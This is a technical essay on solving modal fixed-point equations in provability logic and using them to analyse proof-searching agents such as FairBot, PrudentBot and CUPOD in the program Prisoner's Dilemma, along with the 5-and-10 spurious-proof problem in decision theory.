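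To solve p ↔ φ(p), we require p and φ(p) to have the same value at every world and fill in a table from the bottom world upwards. At each world, the rows already filled in determine the boxes, and the boxes determine p. Gödel's equation gives this table:

| World | □p | p, which equals ¬□p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

Each step determines a single truth value. Without the box, this would fail even at world 0, where p ↔ p allows either value and p ↔ ¬p allows neither.

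The worlds have a meaning in arithmetic. Applying the rule for boxes repeatedly shows that □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, is true at the worlds below n and false from world n on. World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent, so every proof search succeeds. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on.

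We can turn the table back into a formula because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at world n. If p is true at only finitely many worlds, the solution is the disjunction of the formulas for those worlds. If p is false at only finitely many worlds, the solution is the negation of the disjunction of the formulas for the worlds where p is false. In Gödel's table, p is false only at world 0, whose formula simplifies to □⊥, so the solution is ¬□⊥, as before.

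One of these two cases always applies, because the values eventually settle. A boxed formula is true at a world exactly when the formula inside it is true at every lower world, so as we move up the worlds it can change only once, from true to false. If no box changes between one world and the next, the two rows of the table are identical, and no box can change later. At least one box must therefore change at every step before the table settles. If the equation has k different boxed formulas, the table settles by world k. Gödel's equation has one, and its table settles at world 1.

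We still need to show that the settled value is the formula's truth value in arithmetic. Logicians normally evaluate modal formulas on branching structures of worlds instead of a single line. In 1971 Krister Segerberg showed that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite tree, where a box means "true at all worlds further along the branches". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not know that GL was connected to arithmetic.

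For a formula without variables, the branching makes no difference. If the longest path onwards from a world in such a tree has n steps, that world has access to at least one world whose longest path has k steps, for each k less than n, and to none whose longest path has n or more. By induction, the truth value of a variable-free formula at a world depends only on n, so it is the same as at world n of the single line. GL and GL.3, the logic of linear orders of worlds, therefore have the same variable-free theorems, which is how *Modelling of logical systems by means of their fragments* (2025) states the result. The argument fails for formulas with variables, since a variable q may be true at one world and false at another with the same n.

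If a variable-free formula φ is true from world N onwards, then ¬□ᴺ⊥ → φ is true at every world, because ¬□ᴺ⊥ is false at all the worlds below N. GL therefore proves ¬□ᴺ⊥ → φ, and by arithmetical soundness PA does too. PA+N has ¬□ᴺ⊥ as an axiom (or, if N is 0, needs no extra axiom), so it proves φ. Because PA+N proves only truths, φ is true. If φ is false from world N onwards, the same argument shows that PA+N proves ¬φ. The table therefore shows both the truth value and how strong a system is needed to prove it. For example, Gödel's sentence is true, and PA+1 proves it but PA does not.

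### Slepnev's four cases

Slepnev's agent follows the equation A ↔ □(A → o), where A is true if the agent acts and o is the outcome it wants. cousin_it solves it for four choices of o. The right side has nothing outside the box, so B(⊤) is just ⊤, and we replace every A inside the box with ⊤. This gives □(⊤ → o), which simplifies to □o, with ⊤ in place of any A in o. So the agent acts exactly if PA proves the formula we get from o by replacing "the agent acts" with a statement that is always true.

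- If o is ⊤, the solution is □(⊤ → ⊤), which is ⊤.
- If o is ⊥, it is □(⊤ → ⊥), which is □⊥.
- If o is A, it is □(⊤ → ⊤) again, which is ⊤.
- If o is ¬A, it is □(⊤ → ¬⊤), which is □⊥.

The tables agree. At world 0 the box is true, so A is true in all four cases. If o is ⊤ or A, the implication A → o is true at every world, so the box is too. If o is ⊥ or ¬A, then A → o is false at world 0, because A is true there and o is false, so the box is false at world 1 and every world above it.

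| Outcome o | A at worlds 0, 1, 2 | Solution for A | Does the agent act? | Does it get the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | true, true, true | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | true, false, false | □⊥ | no | no |
| A | true, true, true | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | true, false, false | □⊥ | no | yes |

In the third case, where the light comes on if and only if the agent presses the switch, the agent presses it. In the fourth, pressing turns the light off, and the agent leaves the switch alone. The outcome depends on the action only in these two cases, and the agent achieves its goal in both. In the first case, the agent presses the switch even though pressing makes no difference. In the second, where the outcome is impossible, it doesn't press because it cannot prove that pressing would turn the light on.

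When the agent refrains, A is equivalent to □⊥, a false sentence that PA cannot refute. PA+1 proves that the agent refrains, but PA cannot prove this for any choice of o. If PA proved ¬A, it would also prove A → o, because a false sentence implies everything. The agent would then find this proof and act, so PA would have proved a false sentence.

Equations with several unknowns go into one table with a column for each. Take the agent with three actions from the previous section, which looks for a proof in favour of action 1, then of action 2, and falls back on action 3. Let the outcome o occur only if the agent takes action 2, so that o is a₂. The condition for action 2 then includes □(a₂ → a₂), which is always true, and the equations become

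a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → a₂)

a₂ ↔ ¬□(a₁ → a₂)

a₃ ↔ ⊥

| World | □(a₁ → a₂) | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |

The agent takes action 2 and gets the outcome. At world 0, however, it takes action 1, because an inconsistent PA proves every sentence, including a₁ → a₂, and the agent considers action 1 first. The agent therefore takes action 2 if and only if PA is consistent.

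Substitution also works with several unknowns. We solve the first equation for its own unknown, treating the others as ordinary variables, then substitute the solution into the remaining equations and repeat until none is left. Here the first two equations imply that a₂ is ¬a₁, so the first becomes a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → ¬a₁). This is Slepnev's fourth case, and its solution is □⊥.

### When both sides are modal agents

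For two modal agents X and Y, the unknowns are [X(Y)] and [Y(X)]. If neither agent consults simpler agents, the equations are

[X(Y)] ↔ φ_X([Y(X)])

[Y(X)] ↔ φ_Y([X(Y)])

and putting the second into the first gives [X(Y)] ↔ φ_X(φ_Y([X(Y)])). The right-hand side is still fully modalised, so the fixed point theorem applies. It supplies a formula ψ without variables that solves p ↔ φ_X(φ_Y(p)). If the agents do consult simpler ones, we first solve the games against those, starting from the lowest ranks, and insert the solutions, which contain no variables either.

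Barasz and colleagues prove that PA ⊢ [X(Y)] ↔ ψ. Both [X(Y)] and ψ solve the same equation, so by uniqueness PA proves them equivalent. The formulas of two modal agents therefore completely determine how they act against each other, and changing either agent's programming language or Gödel numbering would not affect the result. Because ψ has no variables, the truth values in its table eventually stop changing, and some PA+n proves either that X cooperates with Y or that it defects. An agent that cooperates if and only if all the systems PA+n together are consistent therefore cannot be a modal agent, since no PA+n decides what it does.

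For example, let X be FairBot, with the formula □p, and let Y be a contrary agent with the formula ¬□p, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Let x be [X(Y)] and y be [Y(X)]. Then x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□x.

| World | □x | □y | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

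This table has two boxed formulas and settles only at world 2. FairBot defects, since x is □⊥, and the contrary agent cooperates, since y is ¬□□⊥. With the usual payoffs, FairBot gets 3 and its opponent gets 0. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, but only PA+2 can prove that the other agent cooperates. Arbital works through the same pair and reaches an equivalent formula for y, but calls it false in arithmetic. The formula is true because PA+1 is consistent.

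The theorem about formulas requires both players to be modal agents. The earlier result was that a modal agent responds only to its opponent's behaviour, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent. That result needs no fixed points and holds against any opponent whose behaviour a formula of arithmetic can describe.

### Programs that do the calculation

Filling in tables is mechanical, and Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a Haskell program to do it. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, the program efficiently calculates how two agents defined in provability logic act against each other. It works out the fixed point from the possible-worlds semantics rather than by searching for proofs, and the team used it to check the paper's results.

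The evaluator also helped the team find new agents. In his announcement of the paper, Patrick LaVictoire recalls that they wanted an unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. Their best candidate, Masquerade, failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. They found PrudentBot, which meets all the conditions, only once they had the evaluator.

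Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later extended the program to modal UDT, an agent that searches for a proof that some action leads to the best possible outcome, then the next best, and so on. They tried it on the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. The program calculated that modal UDT takes its default action, which is programmed in for when every search fails. This contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof, found a mistake, and then proved by hand that the program was right. Fallenstein had warned that they wrote the extension quickly and could not guarantee its correctness, so the agreement checked both the code and the proof.

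Solving these problems takes little computation because they end in formulas without variables. Deciding whether GL proves a modal formula is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that this holds even for formulas with only one variable, but that formulas with none can be decided in polynomial time. *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025) points out that there are still infinitely many inequivalent variable-free formulas. Examples are □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on.

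The table method shows why the equations can be solved efficiently. Equations with k boxed formulas need only the rows for worlds 0 to k. We can fill in each row in one pass through the equations, because □D is true at a world exactly when both □D and D are true at the world just below. The work therefore grows at most with the square of the equations' length. Using a single box to express provability in all the systems PA+n also helps. Pakhomov's own theorem concerns GLP, Giorgi Japaridze's logic with a separate box for each of a series of increasingly strong notions of provability. In GLP, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for formulas without variables.

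These are the computing resources an observer needs to calculate what the agents do. The agents themselves consult an oracle, but a real program in their place would have to search for the proofs.

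## Designing agents that cooperate and cannot be exploited

The methods for solving modal equations work for any pair of modal agents, including badly designed ones. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs has to submit one agent without knowing the opponent. CooperateBot, whose formula is ⊤, gets 0 from any program that defects against it. DefectBot, whose formula is ⊥, always gets at least 1, but two DefectBots get only 1 each. CliqueBot cooperates safely, but only with exact copies of itself. A better agent would be unexploitable, as DefectBot and CliqueBot are, and would also cooperate with suitable opponents regardless of how their code is written.

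### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C" then return C
    else return D
```

FairBot's modal formula is [FairBot(Z)] ↔ □[Z(FairBot)]. In announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, Patrick LaVictoire traces the algorithm to a 2010 post by Slepnev on the forum LessWrong.

If a means "I cooperate" and o means "my opponent cooperates", FairBot is also a special case of Slepnev's equation a ↔ □(a → o), whose solution is □o. So an agent that cooperates when its cooperation provably implies the opponent's is the same agent as FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes another equivalent rule, due to James Payor, under which an agent cooperates if PA proves that its own *provable* cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation. The equation for this rule is a ↔ □(□a → o). Replacing a with ⊤ inside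 the box, as the substitution method requires, gives □(□⊤ → o), which also simplifies to □o.

FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. PA proves only truths, so whenever FairBot cooperates, the opponent does too. The argument requires no assumptions about the opponent, so it holds against every program.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, in which each FairBot defects because there is no proof that the other cooperates. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, using a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search for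 a proof would fail and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that proving the other program cooperates would require proving that it finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on without end.

This guess is wrong. If the two programs are exact copies, the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to its own provability, so it is a Henkin sentence and PA proves it. But the result does not depend on their being copies. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two differently written versions, let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of these lines:

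1. □B → A, from the code of FairBot₁.
2. □A → B, from the code of FairBot₂.
3. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of a conjunction gives a proof of each part.
5. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. A ∧ B, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a "Löbian circle" and credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too.

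The derivation uses only the fact that each program cooperates *if* a suitable proof exists. It never follows the searches step by step, so it avoids the regress that Critch and colleagues' audiences expected. There is no matching derivation of mutual defection. To prove that FairBot₁ defects, PA would have to prove that PA has no proof of B, which would amount to proving its own consistency, and PA cannot do that.

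### Different languages and different proof systems

The Löbian circle relies only on lines 1 and 2, which are true of any two programs that follow FairBot's rule. A FairBot written in Python therefore cooperates with one written in C++, which two CliqueBots would not do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBots that search for proofs also cooperate with a simulating FairBot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

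The two FairBots need not use the same proof system. Suppose FairBot₁ looks for proofs in a system T₁ and FairBot₂ in a system T₂. Barasz and colleagues point out that the argument still works if Löb's theorem holds for some system S, T₁ and T₂ both prove everything that S proves, and S can verify that they do. Read □ as provability in S. If S proves B, then T₁ also proves B, so FairBot₁ cooperates. S can prove this implication, which is line 1. Line 2 follows in the same way. S therefore proves A ∧ B, and so do T₁ and T₂.

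The part that the two systems share can be much weaker than either system. The paper's example pairs PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, with PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. No consistent system contains both axioms, but both systems contain PA, which is enough for the two FairBots to cooperate.

Cooperation between FairBots therefore does not require both proof systems to be sound, meaning that they prove only truths, but unexploitability does require soundness. By Gödel's second theorem, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent system, but the new axiom is false. A FairBot that uses this system might face an opponent with the formula □⊥, which cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The false axiom immediately gives a proof that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates. But PA is consistent, so the opponent defects and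 the FairBot gets 0. A player who submits FairBot thus has to trust that its proof system is right about what programs do, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

### Should an agent cooperate with CooperateBot?

Against CooperateBot, FairBot's formula becomes □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, so FairBot cooperates. It gets 2 points but would have got 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. They expect some readers to admire an agent that cooperates with those that blindly trust it, and reply that it is too tempting to think of the programs as people. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and make its host sick enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and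 the virus corresponds to CooperateBot because it almost certainly won't mutate like this. Nobody thinks the sick person should infect friends to repay the virus. In the announcement of Barasz and colleagues' paper, LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks. Any natural process that does not predict an agent's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and an agent should not make concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

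Barasz and colleagues state two limits to this argument. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense. And if the host cared about the virus's welfare as much as that of healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second point addresses much of the moral discomfort about defecting against a trusting opponent, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about.

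The opposing intuition is that fairness means returning cooperation. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* takes this view, saying that cooperating with CooperateBot justifies the name "FairBot". LaVictoire and colleagues concede in a footnote that one might see no great fault in this behaviour.

A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement argues that defecting against CooperateBot can lower the player's own payoff. The commenter describes a series of programs with CooperateBot at level 0. Each higher-level program simulates its opponent against the program one level down and copies what the opponent did there. An agent that defects against CooperateBot therefore meets defection at level 1. If it responds by defecting, it meets defection at level 2 as well, and so on, so it gets 3 points at level 0 and 1 at every level above, while FairBot gets 2 at every level. LaVictoire replied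 that he would still defect against all these programs unless he expected the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thinks of as occurring naturally. So whether cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake depends partly on which opponents the player expects to meet.

### PrudentBot

If we accept that it is a mistake, we need an agent that defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. PrudentBot does this by adding a test of how the opponent treats DefectBot:

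```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D" then return C
    else return D
```

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. It also requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, which gives nothing in return. It also defects against an opponent that defects against DefectBot if PA+1 cannot prove that the opponent does so.

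PA proves a variable-free formula if it is true at every world from 0 upwards, and PA+1 proves it if it is true at every world from 1 upwards. We can use this to calculate what PrudentBot does against CooperateBot. PrudentBot's DefectBot test is □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤), which simplifies to □□⊥. This formula is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot defects, and PA+2 proves that it does.

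FairBot's action against DefectBot is □⊥, which is true only at world 0, so the statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot is true from world 1 on. FairBot therefore passes PrudentBot's test, and PrudentBot's formula reduces to [PrudentBot(FairBot)] ↔ □[FairBot(PrudentBot)]. Together with FairBot's own formula, this forms a Löbian circle, so the two agents cooperate.

PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0. It requires a proof that DefectBot cooperates, which exists only if PA is inconsistent, so its action is again □⊥. PrudentBot therefore passes its own test, and two PrudentBots cooperate by the same Löbian argument.

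Barasz and colleagues say that PrudentBot would no longer be able to cooperate with itself if the DefectBot test used PA instead of PA+1, but they don't give the calculation. The table compares PrudentBot with this PA-only variant. Both agents cooperate with DefectBot only at world 0, so the test is □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥) for PrudentBot and □¬□⊥ for the variant.

| World | Test using PA+1 | PrudentBot against itself | Test using PA | PA-only variant against itself |
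|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | true | C |
| 1 | true | C | false | D |
| 2 | true | C | false | D |

The variant fails its own test at world 1 because it cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. In terms of proofs, the variant passes only if PA proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, but proving this requires PA+1.

The PA-only variant defects against every modal agent. All boxes are true at world 0, and a modal agent's opponent appears in its formula only inside boxes, so at world 0 a modal agent acts the same way against all opponents. If it cooperates there, PA does not prove that it defects against DefectBot. If it defects there, PA does not prove that it cooperates with the variant. Either way, one of the two tests fails. PA+1 avoids this problem because it excludes world 0.

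Using a stronger system than PA+1 for the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no risk, because it still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. For example, a commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* considers an agent with the formula □□p, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But its action against DefectBot is □□⊥, which PA+1 cannot refute, so PrudentBot defects against the agent and both get 1. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for the test, it would cooperate with this agent.

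Two PrudentBots of different strengths don't always cooperate. According to LaVictoire, they cooperate if and only if the system each uses for the DefectBot test proves the consistency of the system the other uses to look for cooperation. A PrudentBot that looks for cooperation in PA and applies the DefectBot test in PA+1 therefore does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2 for these tasks, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. LaVictoire would submit a version that looks for cooperation in PA and applies the DefectBot test in PA+N for some large N. This version is still limited, because for any N chosen in advance, an agent such as WaitFairBot can make its cooperation depend on a system stronger than PA+N.

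### All the matches

The table gives the actions and payoffs for every pairing of the four agents, including each agent with itself. The row agent's action and payoff come first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) |
| **DefectBot** | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) |
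| **FairBot** | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |

Over one game against each of the four agents, including itself, CooperateBot gets 4 points in total, DefectBot gets 6, FairBot gets 7 and PrudentBot gets 8. PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against each of these four opponents. Arbital says that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, but this is not true across all modal agents. Against the agent with the formula □□p, FairBot gets 2 points and PrudentBot gets 1.

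*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* observes that one player using FairBot and the other PrudentBot is also a *strong* Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can gain by changing their choices together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and both players would gain by switching to mutual cooperation. When the players choose agents instead, neither can get more than 2 by changing alone, since that would require exploiting an unexploitable opponent. They also cannot both gain by changing together, because any outcome that gives one player more than 2 gives the other less.

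### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot, and Barasz and colleagues call such references "a bit clunky". They prove, however, that no modal agent of rank 0 can do what PrudentBot does. If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

For the proof, let φ(p) be X's formula, where p stands for "the opponent cooperates with X", and let S be the sentence "X cooperates with FairBot".

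1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves [X(CooperateBot)] ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □S is true, so PA proves S ↔ φ(□S).
3. By assumption PA proves S, so by Generalisation it proves □S, and therefore □S ↔ ⊤.
4. Replacing □S with ⊤ in line 2 gives S ↔ φ(⊤).
5. PA proves S, so it proves φ(⊤), which by line 1 is equivalent to X cooperating with CooperateBot.

If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X's formula then has the same input as against CooperateBot, so X must act the same way against both. The theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X does. To tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart, an agent has to check how they act against a third agent.

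The choice of DefectBot as that third party has still struck some readers as arbitrary. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a commenter argues that what matters is whether the opponent would defect against *you* if you defected against it. One proposed replacement applies this idea directly. Let P mean "I cooperate" and Q "my opponent cooperates". The agent cooperates if PA proves both that its provable cooperation leads the opponent to cooperate and that its provable defection leads the opponent to defect:

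P ↔ □((□P → Q) ∧ (□¬P → ¬Q))

The agent's own action appears in the formula, but the fixed point theorem lets us eliminate it, so the agent has rank 0. By the theorem about rank 0 agents, it cannot both defect against CooperateBot and reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. The calculation confirms this. Against FairBot, Q is □P, so the first implication is trivially true. The second becomes □¬P → ¬□P, which holds exactly when PA does not prove both P and ¬P, i.e. when PA is consistent. The equation therefore reduces to P ↔ □¬□⊥, and since PA cannot prove its own consistency, the agent defects against FairBot. The agent's proposer later reached the same conclusion and called the problem apparently fatal.

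### JustBot and two kinds of safety

A test on a third party can also replace FairBot's condition instead of adding to it. JustBot contains a fixed copy of FairBot's code and cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*:

```
JustBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C" then return C
    else return D
```

JustBot's choice doesn't depend on how its opponent acts against JustBot, so it is easy to exploit. If a program cooperates with FairBot's exact source code and defects against everything else, JustBot cooperates with it while it defects, so the program gets 3 points and JustBot gets 0.

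No modal agent can exploit JustBot. JustBot and FairBot both cooperate with any opponent Z exactly when □[Z(FairBot)] is true, so they are behaviourally equivalent. A modal agent has to treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent Z, then Z cooperates with FairBot, and therefore with JustBot too.

JustBot is therefore safe against modal agents but not against all programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are safe against all programs because they require a proof about the opponent's action against themselves. The modal restriction also has a drawback, since no modal agent can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which are the best replies. Barasz and colleagues do not expect agents like JustBot to arise naturally, nor agents like TrollBot, which rewards opponents that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

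### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. An agent with the reverse rule gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Critch and colleagues study both rules for programs that search all proofs up to a fixed length, and call them DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") and CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"). If an oracle replaces the limited search, DUPOC becomes FairBot and CUPOD becomes the modal agent with the formula ¬□¬p.

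CUPOD looks like the nicer of the two. It never exploits its opponent, because it defects only if it has a proof that the opponent defects. But two CUPODs defect against each other. Let A now mean "the first CUPOD *defects* against the second" and B "the second defects against the first". The two programs' codes give

□B → A

□A → B

which are the first two lines of the Löbian circle. The remaining lines follow exactly as before, and PA proves that both programs defect. Löb's theorem does not favour cooperation as such. When both agents take some action if and only if they can prove that the other takes it too, the theorem makes them both take it, whatever the action is.

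CUPOD also does badly against FairBot. Let x mean that FairBot cooperates with CUPOD, and let y mean that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot. Then x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□¬x.

| World | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same outcome for the versions with limited proof searches but leave it as an open problem. A proof would have to show that one program's search runs out while the other program cannot prove that it does.

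They also use the comparison to suggest that some institutions should change their rules before opening their workings to inspection, so that each cooperates once it knows that the other will. Without this change, two institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well, and would defect once they could confidently predict defection, may start to defect when they open up. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious and say that applying their own results to governments or corporations would not be straightforward.

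Critch and colleagues go on to agents that look for proofs of conditionals. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Two such agents might seem stuck in a stand-off, each waiting for the other, but they cooperate. With an oracle this is no surprise, because CIMCIC's rule is Slepnev's equation and the agent is FairBot again. The reversed rule, DIMCID, defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's *defection*. If d means that DIMCID defects and e that the opponent defects, the equation is

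d ↔ □(¬d → e).

Replacing d with ⊤ inside the box gives □(⊥ → e), which is true whatever e is, so with an oracle DIMCID defects against everyone. Critch and colleagues prove that it defects against itself and against CUPOD, as this predicts, but they list mutual cooperation as its outcome against CooperateBot. That cannot be right for an unlimited search. CooperateBot never defects, so e is ⊥ and the equation becomes d ↔ □d, Henkin's equation, whose solution is ⊤. PA does prove that if DIMCID cooperates, then CooperateBot defects, but the implication holds only because DIMCID does not cooperate.

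## Choosing the best action by searching for proofs

FairBot and PrudentBot follow rules designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A more general agent would take any situation and a ranking of its possible outcomes, and look for the action that leads to the best one. Wei Dai proposed such a method, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. In Dai's version, the agent compares policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. It calculates the expected utility of its algorithm always following each policy, and adopts the policy with the highest expected utility.

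Slepnev turned this into a search for proofs. The agent knows the source code of its world and makes a single choice. For each action, it looks for a proof that taking the action implies a certain payoff. But the world includes the agent's own code, so the agent may also prove things about its own choice. This causes problems even when the choice is between two sums of money.

### The 5-and-10 problem

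An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent as a program that takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that this pays more. A simplified version is:

```
World():
    if Agent() = 10 then return 10
    else return 5

Agent():
    if PA proves "(Agent() = 5 → World() = 5) and
                  (Agent() = 10 → World() = 0)" then return 5
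    else return 10
```

One would expect the search to fail, since taking the $10 plainly does not pay 0. To check, let A5 stand for "the agent takes the $5", so that ¬A5 means that it takes the $10. The first half of the quoted sentence becomes A5 → A5, which is always true. World never returns 0, so the second half becomes ¬A5 → ⊥, which is equivalent to A5. The agent's rule therefore reduces to

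A5 ↔ □A5.

This is Henkin's equation, whose only solution is ⊤, and the agent takes the $5.

We can also follow the argument in the programs. Suppose that PA proves the quoted sentence. Then the agent takes the $5 and World returns 5, so the first half is true. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and a false statement implies anything. So PA proves that the sentence is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence. The agent finds a valid proof that the $10 bill is worthless, but the proof works only because the agent does not take the bill. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*.

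Their own agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays x and taking the $10 pays y, for some x greater than y. This makes no difference, because the only possible pairs (x, y) besides (5, 0) are (10, 0) and (10, 5). In this world, either pair turns the quoted sentence into a contradiction, which PA could prove only if it were inconsistent.

Two identical FairBots satisfy the same equation and cooperate because of Löb's theorem, so giving up the theorem to avoid the bad result would also lose the cooperation.

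Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example treats the two bills unequally, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for a provable payoff for each action and take the action with the higher payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that this agent can also fail, depending on the order of its search. Suppose that for the $10 bill it first looks for a proof that the payoff is 0, and for the $5 bill it first looks for a proof that the payoff is 5. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, then PA also proves that taking the $10 pays 0, and the agent finds that proof first. It then compares 0 with 5 and takes the $5. PA can verify this argument, so it proves that if PA proves the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does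 not take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

This argument needs information about the order of the search. The agent must find a proof that the $10 has payoff 0 before it finds a proof of any other payoff for the $10, so it is not enough that such a proof exists. Benson-Tilsen notes that if existence were always enough, we could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

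### Valid proofs that mislead

It may seem that an agent could avoid spurious proofs by looking at the shortest proofs first. In the 5-and-10 problem this works, because the genuine implications follow almost at once from the code of World. But an agent may not control which proofs it sees. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gives an example in which a separate program supplies the proof:

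```
World():
    if Agent(Search()) = 1 then return 5
    else return 10

Agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that some action a is best then return a
    else choose in some other way
```

A proof that a is best has to show that taking a yields some amount u and that not taking it yields at most u. The agent checks the proof before acting on it, so Search cannot make it act on an invalid one. Let X be the sentence "if Agent(Search()) = 1 then World() = 5, and otherwise World() is at most 5", and let Search go through all proofs until it finds one of X. If X is provable, Search finds a proof, the agent returns 1 and World returns 5, which makes X true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that action 1 is best and gets 5, although any other action would have made World return 10.

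A proof P cannot be long enough to contain statements about Agent(P), because those statements would have to include the whole of P. Search therefore has to be a program, and the sentence X refers to the short program that produces P rather than to P itself.

Slepnev concludes that an agent cannot safely use just any source of valid mathematical arguments. A source can be unsafe even if nobody designed it maliciously. Suppose World performs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that the other action is better must include this computation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 doesn't need it and stays about the same length. An agent that starts with the shortest proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the long computation ends with 0 instead of 10, the agent may choose the right action because of a spurious proof.

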